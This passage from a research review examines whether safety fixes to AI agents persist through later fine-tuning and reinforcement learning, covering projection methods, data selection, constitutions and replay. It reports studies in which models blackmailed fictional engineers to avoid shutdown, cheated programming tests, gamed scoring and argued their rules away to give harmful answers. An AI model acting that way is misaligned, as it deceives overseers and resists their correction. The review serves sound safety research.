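Tool use alone does not explain the difference. Plaut cites studies in which agents that search the web became less safe after training for helpfulness, even without harmful examples. Those studies, like the ones on chat models, defined safety as not carrying out harmful requests.

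Plaut's result comes from one benchmark and one training method. DPO learns from stored attempts, so the experiment does not show what happens when an agent explores for itself and finds a risky shortcut that earns more reward. All the training used low-rank updates, which may change a model less than full training does, though ranks of 16 and 64 gave similar results. None of the four models was close to the state of the art.

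### Results from other training pipelines

The closest evidence about reinforcement learning comes from training models not to scheme, for example by secretly breaking rules or underperforming on purpose. Schoen and colleagues (2025) taught models to reason about written rules against such behaviour. According to *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), the effect weakened only slightly when the models then had further reinforcement learning to improve their capabilities. A developer who repairs an agent and then teaches it new skills is in a similar situation.

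*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) also found that better behaviour lasted, but under an easier test. Anthropic's Claude models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to avoid being shut down. Researchers at the company trained models on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent with a large collection of these texts, even though they were not about blackmail.

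To test whether the improvement lasts, researchers prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three were trained first on the constitution documents and then on different sets of conversations. All four then went through reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, the versions that started out better aligned kept their lead throughout. But this reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. The result therefore does not show whether the improvement would survive months of training on programming.

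OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an effect that mostly disappeared. Researchers made three copies of a pretrained model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, trained another on the same number about AI systems that behave badly, and gave the third neither set. All three then had supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

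The copies still differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. On most conversation tests, the copy that had read about well-behaved AI and the one that had read about badly behaved AI behaved about equally well. All three copies had similar average scores on agent tests, which included impossible programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. On some tests, the copy that had read about badly behaved AI did better than the one that had read about well-behaved AI.

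The model was trained on the documents before it had learned to act as an assistant, so this was not a repair of a finished agent. The later tests were also unlike the documents, so the lessons may never have carried over to them. Anthropic's documents, which explained the principles and character it wanted, may have been more effective than OpenAI's fictional scenarios, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to tell.

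Khursheed and colleagues suggest that good behaviour persists when later reinforcement learning does not reward the opposite, but their own experiments show that this isn't always enough. They taught a 20-billion-parameter model several rules, including preferences for American companies and for six cheeses that are common in America. The original model had neither preference, which made it easy to measure whether each one lasted. Later reinforcement learning often weakened the preference for American companies, even when the reward did not oppose the rules, but it mostly left the cheese preference intact. A developer therefore has to test each repaired behaviour separately, even when they all came from the same training.

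### Why a model might return to its earlier behaviour

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They argue that this happens because pretraining uses far more text than safety training and so affects the model more strongly.

Their theory uses the fact that a model which predicts text well can also compress it well. It considers a model that has learned from a large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a much smaller one D₂ (safety training), and a small amount of new data D₃. As D₃ grows, the model compresses both older datasets less well, and

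(rate of change on D₂) / (rate of change on D₁) ≈ |D₁| / |D₂|,

where |D| is the size of a dataset and the two sides may differ by a constant factor. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data deteriorates about 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to a stiff and a soft spring joined end to end. When someone pulls on them, both carry the same force, but the soft spring stretches much further.

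The theorem assumes that the model fits all three datasets together. In practice, developers train on them one after another, and the most recent data can have a large influence even when there is little of it. The theorem also assumes a particular distribution of probabilities in the data, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge as its main theoretical limitation.

They tested the idea in two ways. First, they divided a fine-tuning run into three parts and saved the model after each. They then trained an earlier version on answers from a later one, and a later version on answers from an earlier one. Training the later version on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, though some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

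In the second test, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers began safer, but their safety fell faster and they ended up less safe. The decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to the models having nearly returned to their pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. To fit the spring comparison, this result needs the further assumption that a model returns faster when it has moved further away, because the comparison alone would suggest that more safety data makes safe behaviour harder to dislodge. The test also differs from ordinary further training because the later examples directly opposed the earlier ones.

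Elasticity fits the gradual loss of refusals in chat models. But Plaut's agents kept most of their safety gain, even though their safety data was tiny compared with their pretraining data. Dataset size therefore can't be the only thing that determines whether a repair lasts. How strongly the new training conflicts with the old behaviour must also matter.

Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) argue in *Alignment Inertia* that some trained behaviour is hard to change even on purpose. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to apply a stricter hate speech policy and checked 127 posts that it had previously allowed. The model changed its decision on only 27. But 99 of the posts were labelled neither hateful nor offensive, so the stricter policy gave little reason to remove them. The paper's figures imply that the model changed its decision on 22 of the other 28, which is much weaker evidence of resistance.

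### Removing the part of an update that does harm

If later training damages a repair because the two conflict, a developer can look for the conflict in each update. Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on the new skill and g_safe the gradient of the loss on an example of the repaired behaviour. Training moves the parameters by −η·g_new, where η is the step size. To a first approximation, this changes the safety loss by

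−η · (g_safe · g_new).

When the product in brackets is negative, the safety loss rises. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) then removes the conflicting part of the new gradient:

g′ = g_new − [(g_new · g_safe) / ‖g_safe‖²] · g_safe

Suppose a model has two parameters, with gradients g_safe = (1, 0) and g_new = (−3, 4). Their dot product is −3, so an ordinary update would raise the safety loss by about 3η. The formula gives g′ = (0, 4), which leaves the safety loss unchanged to a first approximation and keeps all the movement in the second parameter. The method also adds a small multiple of g_safe, so each update slightly reinforces the old behaviour.

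Zhang and colleagues remove several directions at once. Before each update, they calculate the safety gradient from a single example, in which the model declines to explain how to bypass safety checks. If this gradient conflicts with the new one, they arrange the safety gradient for each block of parameters as a matrix, find its strongest k directions, and subtract the part of the new gradient that lies along them:

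G′ = G_new − U·Uᵀ·G_new,

where the columns of U are those directions. A k of about 10 was enough. In Llama, ten directions accounted for 85 per cent of the safety gradient's squared size, compared with 45 per cent for mathematics and 35 per cent for code. Removing so few directions should leave plenty of room to learn. Under their assumptions, the guaranteed rate of learning slows by a factor of r/(r − k), where r is the number of rows in the matrix. With r = 4,096 and k = 10, that is about 0.2 per cent.

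The table shows the percentage of malicious requests that the models answered and their scores on the new skill, after five passes through the harmless data.

| Model and new skill | Requests answered before | After ordinary training | After training with projection | Skill, ordinary training | Skill, with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, maths | 1.5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| Llama, code | 1.5 | 28.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 98.0 |
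| Mistral, maths | 23.6 | 29.4 | 1.8 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Mistral, code | 23.6 | 34.5 | 4.2 | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| Qwen, maths | 12.1 | 14.5 | 0.3 | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| Qwen, code | 12.1 | 21.8 | 1.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

Zhang and colleagues report two different figures for Qwen after ordinary training on code, 21.8 and 27.0 per cent, but the improvement is large with either one. Projection lowered scores on the new skill by at most half a point. The models even became safer than they were at the start, perhaps because the method does not change updates that reduce the safety loss.

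Projection protects only behaviour that the stored example represents. One stored refusal was enough to protect refusals of many other requests, since these seem to depend on similar changes to the parameters. The warehouse cart's developer would have to store an example of braking in front of a pallet, and it is less clear that this would also protect steering around the pallet. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes the idea that safety has its own directions. It examines the difference between a model's parameters before and after safety training, while Zhang and colleagues recalculate the gradient at every step, so both findings could be true. But where safety and a new skill depend on the same directions, removing those directions from the updates would also make the skill slower to learn.

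A developer can also use projection during the repair itself, to protect general abilities. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove the parts of each safety update that conflict with those abilities, which they represent with a small set of ordinary examples.

### Leaving out the examples that do most harm

A developer who no longer has examples of the repaired behaviour can change the new training data instead. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that harmless examples differ greatly in how much they damage safety. They measured each example by the length of its gradient, G_i = ‖∇L_i‖, which is large when the model's usual answer is far from the one in the data. Many examples with large gradients had very short answers, while the models usually wrote long ones.

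Qwen 2.5 7B was trained on 3,000 harmless examples chosen in different ways. Before this training, 2.1 per cent of attacks on the model succeeded. The rate rose to 18.4 per cent after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7 per cent after a random selection, and 5.8 per cent after examples with gradients near the median. The large-gradient examples also moved the model's predictions closer to those of the pretrained model and further from those of the safety-trained one. These results with harmless data support the elasticity account, but they do not show that the amount of pretraining data is the cause.

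Their method filters each batch as follows:

1. Calculate the loss on every example and discard those more than one standard deviation from the average.
2. Calculate the gradient length of each remaining example.
3. Train on the examples closest to the median length, keeping a number equal to a fifth of the original batch.

The researchers then trained three models on four tasks in turn: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the stages of training and three runs. Orthogonal LoRA keeps the low-rank updates for different tasks separate.

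| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random selection | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| KL penalty | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| Orthogonal LoRA | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Selection by gradient | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

Selecting examples by gradient worked best for all three models, though its lead over orthogonal LoRA on Qwen3 was small compared with the variation in the results. Random selection also helped, probably because the models trained on fewer examples. Capping large gradients without leaving out any examples reduced the figure for Qwen 2.5 only to 31.2 per cent. The benefit therefore depended on which examples the model learned from, not only on the size of each update.

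Average performance on the new tasks rose from 59.1 to 60.9 per cent for Qwen 2.5 and from 54.2 to 58.1 per cent for Qwen3, and stayed about the same for Llama. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients protected safety further but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Such a filter could cause more trouble when the new skill requires answers very unlike the model's usual ones, because it would discard many of the examples that teach the skill. Filtering also adds 51 per cent to the computation. Bach and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, tested their protection during supervised training, so neither study shows how well such protection would work when an agent learns new skills by reinforcement learning.

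## Does a repair survive training that rewards the old fault?

Ordinary further training weakens a repair only as a side effect. When the later reward favours the old fault, the same updates that raise the agent's score also undo the repair. Suppose a developer has taught the warehouse cart to brake in front of fallen pallets, then trains it to work faster in a new simulator without noticing that the simulator does not register collisions with pallets. A cart that drives through a pallet delivers its parcel sooner and earns more reward, so it learns not to brake.

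Developers can set up training that rewards the old fault without meaning to. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, point out that language models train on tasks with imperfect rewards. A program may pass its tests without solving the problem, and an agent may fool the software that checks its work. A developer who repairs a model and then trains it on many such tasks will probably overlook some loopholes.

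### Rewarding a model for breaking its constitution

Khursheed and colleagues created this conflict on purpose. The constitution they used to train their 20-billion-parameter model to prefer American companies and certain cheeses also included rules to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. They trained the model on these rules in three stages, first with documents describing them, then with example answers that followed them, and finally with reinforcement learning in which another model scored its answers against the constitution.

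The researchers then used further reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking the rule against harm. The model earned reward for answering harmful requests written in one style and lost reward for answering the same requests written in plain language. The table shows how many new requests in that style received a seriously harmful answer. Ranges cover different versions of the model.

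| Model | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82% | 92% |
| Original model, with a reward for following the constitution on other requests | 67% | Not run |
| Constitution-trained model | 51–71% | 85–91% |
| Constitution-trained model, with a reward for following the constitution on other requests | 16–32% | 57–73% |

The constitution slowed the relapse but did not stop it. Before any of this training, the original model answered 8 per cent of these requests harmfully, and both models ended up far worse than that. The persistence measure used for ordinary further training would be negative here.

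Continuing to reward the model for following its constitution slowed the relapse further, but this reward never applied to the requests where training rewarded the fault. On those requests, a harmful answer always received a higher reward than a refusal, and the model could collect both rewards by following its constitution everywhere else. Penalizing those harmful answers by more than the model gained from them would have removed the incentive.

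The rule against harm does not seem to have caused the delay. When the researchers removed it from the constitution and repeated the training, the model gave harmful answers to 59 per cent of the requests after 60 steps, compared with averages of 55 to 64 per cent for models with the rule. It also made little difference whether the constitution listed the rules without reasons, said they applied because the constitution assigned them, or derived them from a broader value.

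### Explaining the rules away

The constitution-trained models had retained their rules. By step 120, 92 per cent of their harmful answers came after reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34 per cent for the original model after the same training. In one model's reasoning, a crime was non-violent and so fell outside a rule about serious harm. In another's, the object in question was "just a small weapon".

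Putting the constitution's text back into the models' instructions reduced harmful answers in all 12 runs that Khursheed and colleagues tested, but most of the increase remained. A developer who can read a model's reasoning could still search it during training for arguments that a rule does not apply and, if any appear, stop the run to look for a faulty reward.

### Coding tasks with loopholes

A second experiment more closely resembled an accidental loophole. Khursheed and colleagues trained the models for 50 steps on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. They then tested the models on problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the models could pass only by cheating. The original model's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent. Two constitution-trained models reached averages of 52 and 13 per cent. The researchers consider this difference no larger than the variation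 between repeated runs.

The loopholes seem to have caused most of the cheating. After the same amount of training on bug-fixing tasks without deliberate loopholes, the two constitution-trained models cheated on only 0.5 and 6.4 per cent of the test problems.

Mixing questions about the constitution into the training did not reduce cheating on the coding problems, but it did help on written tasks that stated how the answer would be scored. On those tasks, the two models gamed the score 26 and 24 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for both when ordinary conversation was mixed in instead. The constitution questions and the written tasks were single exchanges, while the coding problems took many steps. Continued practice may therefore help only in situations that resemble it, and the researchers suggest that multi-step examples might work better.

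Some of what the models had learned survived. After the same coding training, even without the extra questions, they gamed the written tasks about half as often as the original model. After the training on harmful requests, they lied barely more than before, while the original model lied more. But after that training, every model, with or without the constitution, took harmful actions more often in simulated office tasks.

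### How replay preserves restraint

The constitution-trained models learned from new rewards while their earlier training receded into the past. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model how long restraint should last under such conditions. In their model, an agent can either complete its task or follow a rule, and it keeps a count of which choice earned reward in each situation. Suppose following the rule earned reward in the first h encounters with a situation, and completing the task earned it in the next n. The agent then breaks the rule with probability

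(1 + n) / (2 + h + n).

With no experience, this gives the cart an even chance of braking or driving on. After 100 encounters in which braking was rewarded, the cart would need another 100 in which driving on was rewarded before it drove on half the time. But its first violation is more likely than not to happen within 12 of those encounters. This number is roughly √(2h · ln 2), where h is the number of encounters in which braking was rewarded, so it rises to only 37 when h is 1,000. With 100 copies of the cart acting at each encounter, it falls from 37 to 4.

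An agent that forgets older experience loses its restraint faster. If each encounter moves its behaviour 10 per cent of the way towards whatever earned reward most recently, seven encounters are enough to reverse the restraint, however long the agent practised it, because the practised behaviour then carries less than half the weight (0.9⁷ = 0.48).

Brennan and colleagues then tested small neural networks in 144 situations. In 60 of them, only following the rule earned reward. The networks encountered each situation about 139 times before moving to an environment that rewarded only task completion. Prediction networks estimated how often each choice would earn reward and made choices in proportion to those estimates. Reward-seeking networks tried actions and learned to repeat those that earned reward. Some networks trained only on the newest observation, while others used full replay, training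 on random samples from their whole history. The table shows how often the networks broke the rule in the 60 situations.

| Network | Training data | Encounters per situation after the reward changed | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Newest observation | 3.5 | 99.9% |
| Prediction | Whole history | 21 | 12.3% |
| Reward-seeking | Newest observation | 10 | 100% |
| Reward-seeking | Whole history | 21 | 0.01% at most |

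Replay worked because the old observations still outnumbered the new ones. Only about 21 of the 160 observations of each situation, or 13 per cent, favoured breaking the rule, close to the prediction network's 12.3 per cent. The share of observations that favour breaking the rule grows as the new training continues. In longer runs, the prediction network with full replay broke the rule half the time after 129 encounters with the new reward. When it had practised ten times as long beforehand, reaching that rate took 1,197 encounters. Without replay, one encounter was enough in both cases.

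The reward-seeking network favours whichever action has been rewarded more often, so it kept to the rule almost perfectly. The researchers stopped its training before the new observations outnumbered the old ones. The network was also easier to push into breaking the rule than the table suggests. Before the reward changed, the researchers tested it in situations where the rule still applied, raising the stated value of completing the task to twice the highest value used in its training. It broke the rule 69 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the prediction network with full replay.

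Replay also preserves faults learned earlier. The networks first had about 14 encounters per situation that rewarded only task completion, then 139 that rewarded following the rule. The prediction network with full replay still broke the rule about 10 per cent of the time. A developer repairing a fault should therefore replay the examples used for the repair, but not the earlier training that taught the fault.

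For a language-model agent, replay could mean keeping the tasks used in the repair, with their own reward, in every later stage of training. Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment to test the effect of replay on a language model, but they have not run it.

### Behaviour that the agent never tries

On-policy learning itself offers some protection. GRPO can't reinforce a fault that the agent never commits, just as it can't reinforce success when every attempt fails. The rarer the fault is among the agent's attempts, the less often the reward can reinforce it.

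This may explain why constitution training delayed the relapse even without a rule against harm. Before the opposing training, the models without that rule gave harmful answers to at most 0.7 per cent of requests in the rewarded style, compared with 8.1 per cent for the original model. If these rates applied to single attempts, at most 11 per cent of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one harmful answer, compared with 74 per cent for the original. Khursheed and colleagues did not test this explanation.

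Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, provide more direct evidence. They used GRPO to train 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three simulated settings. Depending on the setting, the model acted as a therapist for people with problems such as addiction, advised people who were considering a harmful activity for the first time, or answered political questions. A language model rated the replies on behalf of the users. Half the users favoured replies that encouraged them or echoed their politics, while the others wanted sound or balanced answers.

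In the therapy setting, two 7-billion-parameter models without instruction or safety training learned to exploit the first group about as much as the smallest chat models did. Chat models of the same size showed little or no such behaviour. The researchers conclude that safety training kept harmful replies rare enough that the reward seldom reinforced them. But chat models receive other training too, and the comparison covered only one setting.

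Larger chat models exploited users less than smaller ones in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more in the advice setting (+0.81) and on political questions (+0.72). We can't tell whether the effect of safety training also changes direction between settings, because the researchers compared models with and without it only in the therapy setting.

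Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to details of the task. They made the advice setting more like the therapy one by giving the model a therapist's role, stating which users were vulnerable, and removing clues from the users' writing style. The correlation with model size then moved close to that in the therapy setting. Larger models seem better at responding to an explicit reason for caution, but also at noticing subtle signs that a user will reward bad advice.

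A clean test before the later training does not show that the protection will hold. In the therapy setting, three Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with no measured exploitation. By the end, the 4-billion-parameter model exploited users more than two smaller Qwen models did. Khursheed and colleagues chose a different signal, to which the original model gave no harmful answers in testing. After 150 training steps, the model answered 96 per cent of harmful requests that carried the signal. Their reward scored how fully each answer met the request, so it might have changed the model gradually by favouring slightly more forthcoming answers.

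Training on someone else's examples bypasses the protection, because the model does not have to produce the behaviour before learning it. The ten harmful examples that undid GPT-3.5's safety training fit this explanation, although Eshuijs and colleagues did not run such training. An exploration bonus could also weaken the protection by encouraging the agent to try actions that the repair had made rare.

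### Limiting the spread of a returning fault

Learning to cheat on programming tests can also make a model behave badly in other situations. Jose and Stastny tested two ways of preventing this in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. The first was an inoculation prompt, an instruction present during reinforcement learning that describes cheating as acceptable in this case. The second tried to teach the same idea beforehand, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. If this had worked, it could have protected a model during later training that its developer did not control.

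The documents appeared to work, as the model spoke favourably of cheating, defended this view in debates and judged its own cheating more kindly. The researchers then trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints on how to cheat. They scored its wider behaviour on ten measures, including whether it would frame a colleague or blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system.

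Models without either protection had average misalignment scores of 0.25 to 0.36 after learning to cheat. Models that had trained on the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, so the documents had made the problem worse. Models with inoculation prompts scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. However, their rate of cheating still reached nearly 100 per cent, so the prompts would not have preserved a repair meant to stop the cheating.

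Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents failed because the model already associated cheating with bad character. In another experiment, they used documents to link cheating with a preference for judging actions by their consequences, an association the model did not already have. After learning to cheat, this model did judge actions by their consequences more often when answering moral questions. Training beliefs into a model can therefore affect what it learns later, but a developer can't tell from the model's stated beliefs whether an older association remains.

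Inoculation prompts require control over the later training and can make a model learn to cheat faster. Jose and Stastny also cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit on other models.

### Slowing a relapse or preventing it

The value of a delay depends on how long the later training lasts. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, the constitution reduced harmful answers by about 22 percentage points after 60 steps of training, but by at most 7 points after 120 steps. A delay gives developers time to detect the relapse only if they keep testing for the old fault throughout training.

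An accidental loophole would probably undo a repair more slowly than these studies suggest. The researchers rewarded the fault in between a quarter and all of the training tasks, while a real collection might contain only a few loopholes. Rarer loopholes may still do the same damage over a longer run, as Shen found with rule-breaking agents. The three language-model studies also updated only small sets of added parameters, ran the later training for 24 to 300 steps, and relied mainly on other language models to judge behaviour. None started with an accidental fault that someone had then repaired, so they test how well restraint taught in advance lasts.

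To prevent a relapse, the developer has to remove the incentive or make the action unavailable. If the cart's developer makes the new simulator register collisions, the cart no longer gains reward by driving through a pallet. If the developer can't find every loophole, the agent has to keep receiving correct rewards alongside the faulty ones. In Brennan and colleagues' counting model, the agent eventually breaks the rule as often as the environment rewards it for doing so, so if one pallet in ten goes unregistered, the cart eventually drives into one pallet in ten. An agent that instead maximises its average reward would keep braking as long as braking earned more reward overall.

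A stronger initial commitment to the rule only delays violations. When Brennan and colleagues started their counting agent as if it had already seen the rule rewarded 10,000 times, then gave it 100 real encounters, the first violation was likely within 119 encounters with the opposite reward instead of 12. Only an outright ban prevented violations. For the cart, this could be a separate brake that the policy cannot override. But a ban can't adapt if the rule is wrong, and the cart would stop even for a pallet that someone wanted it to push aside.
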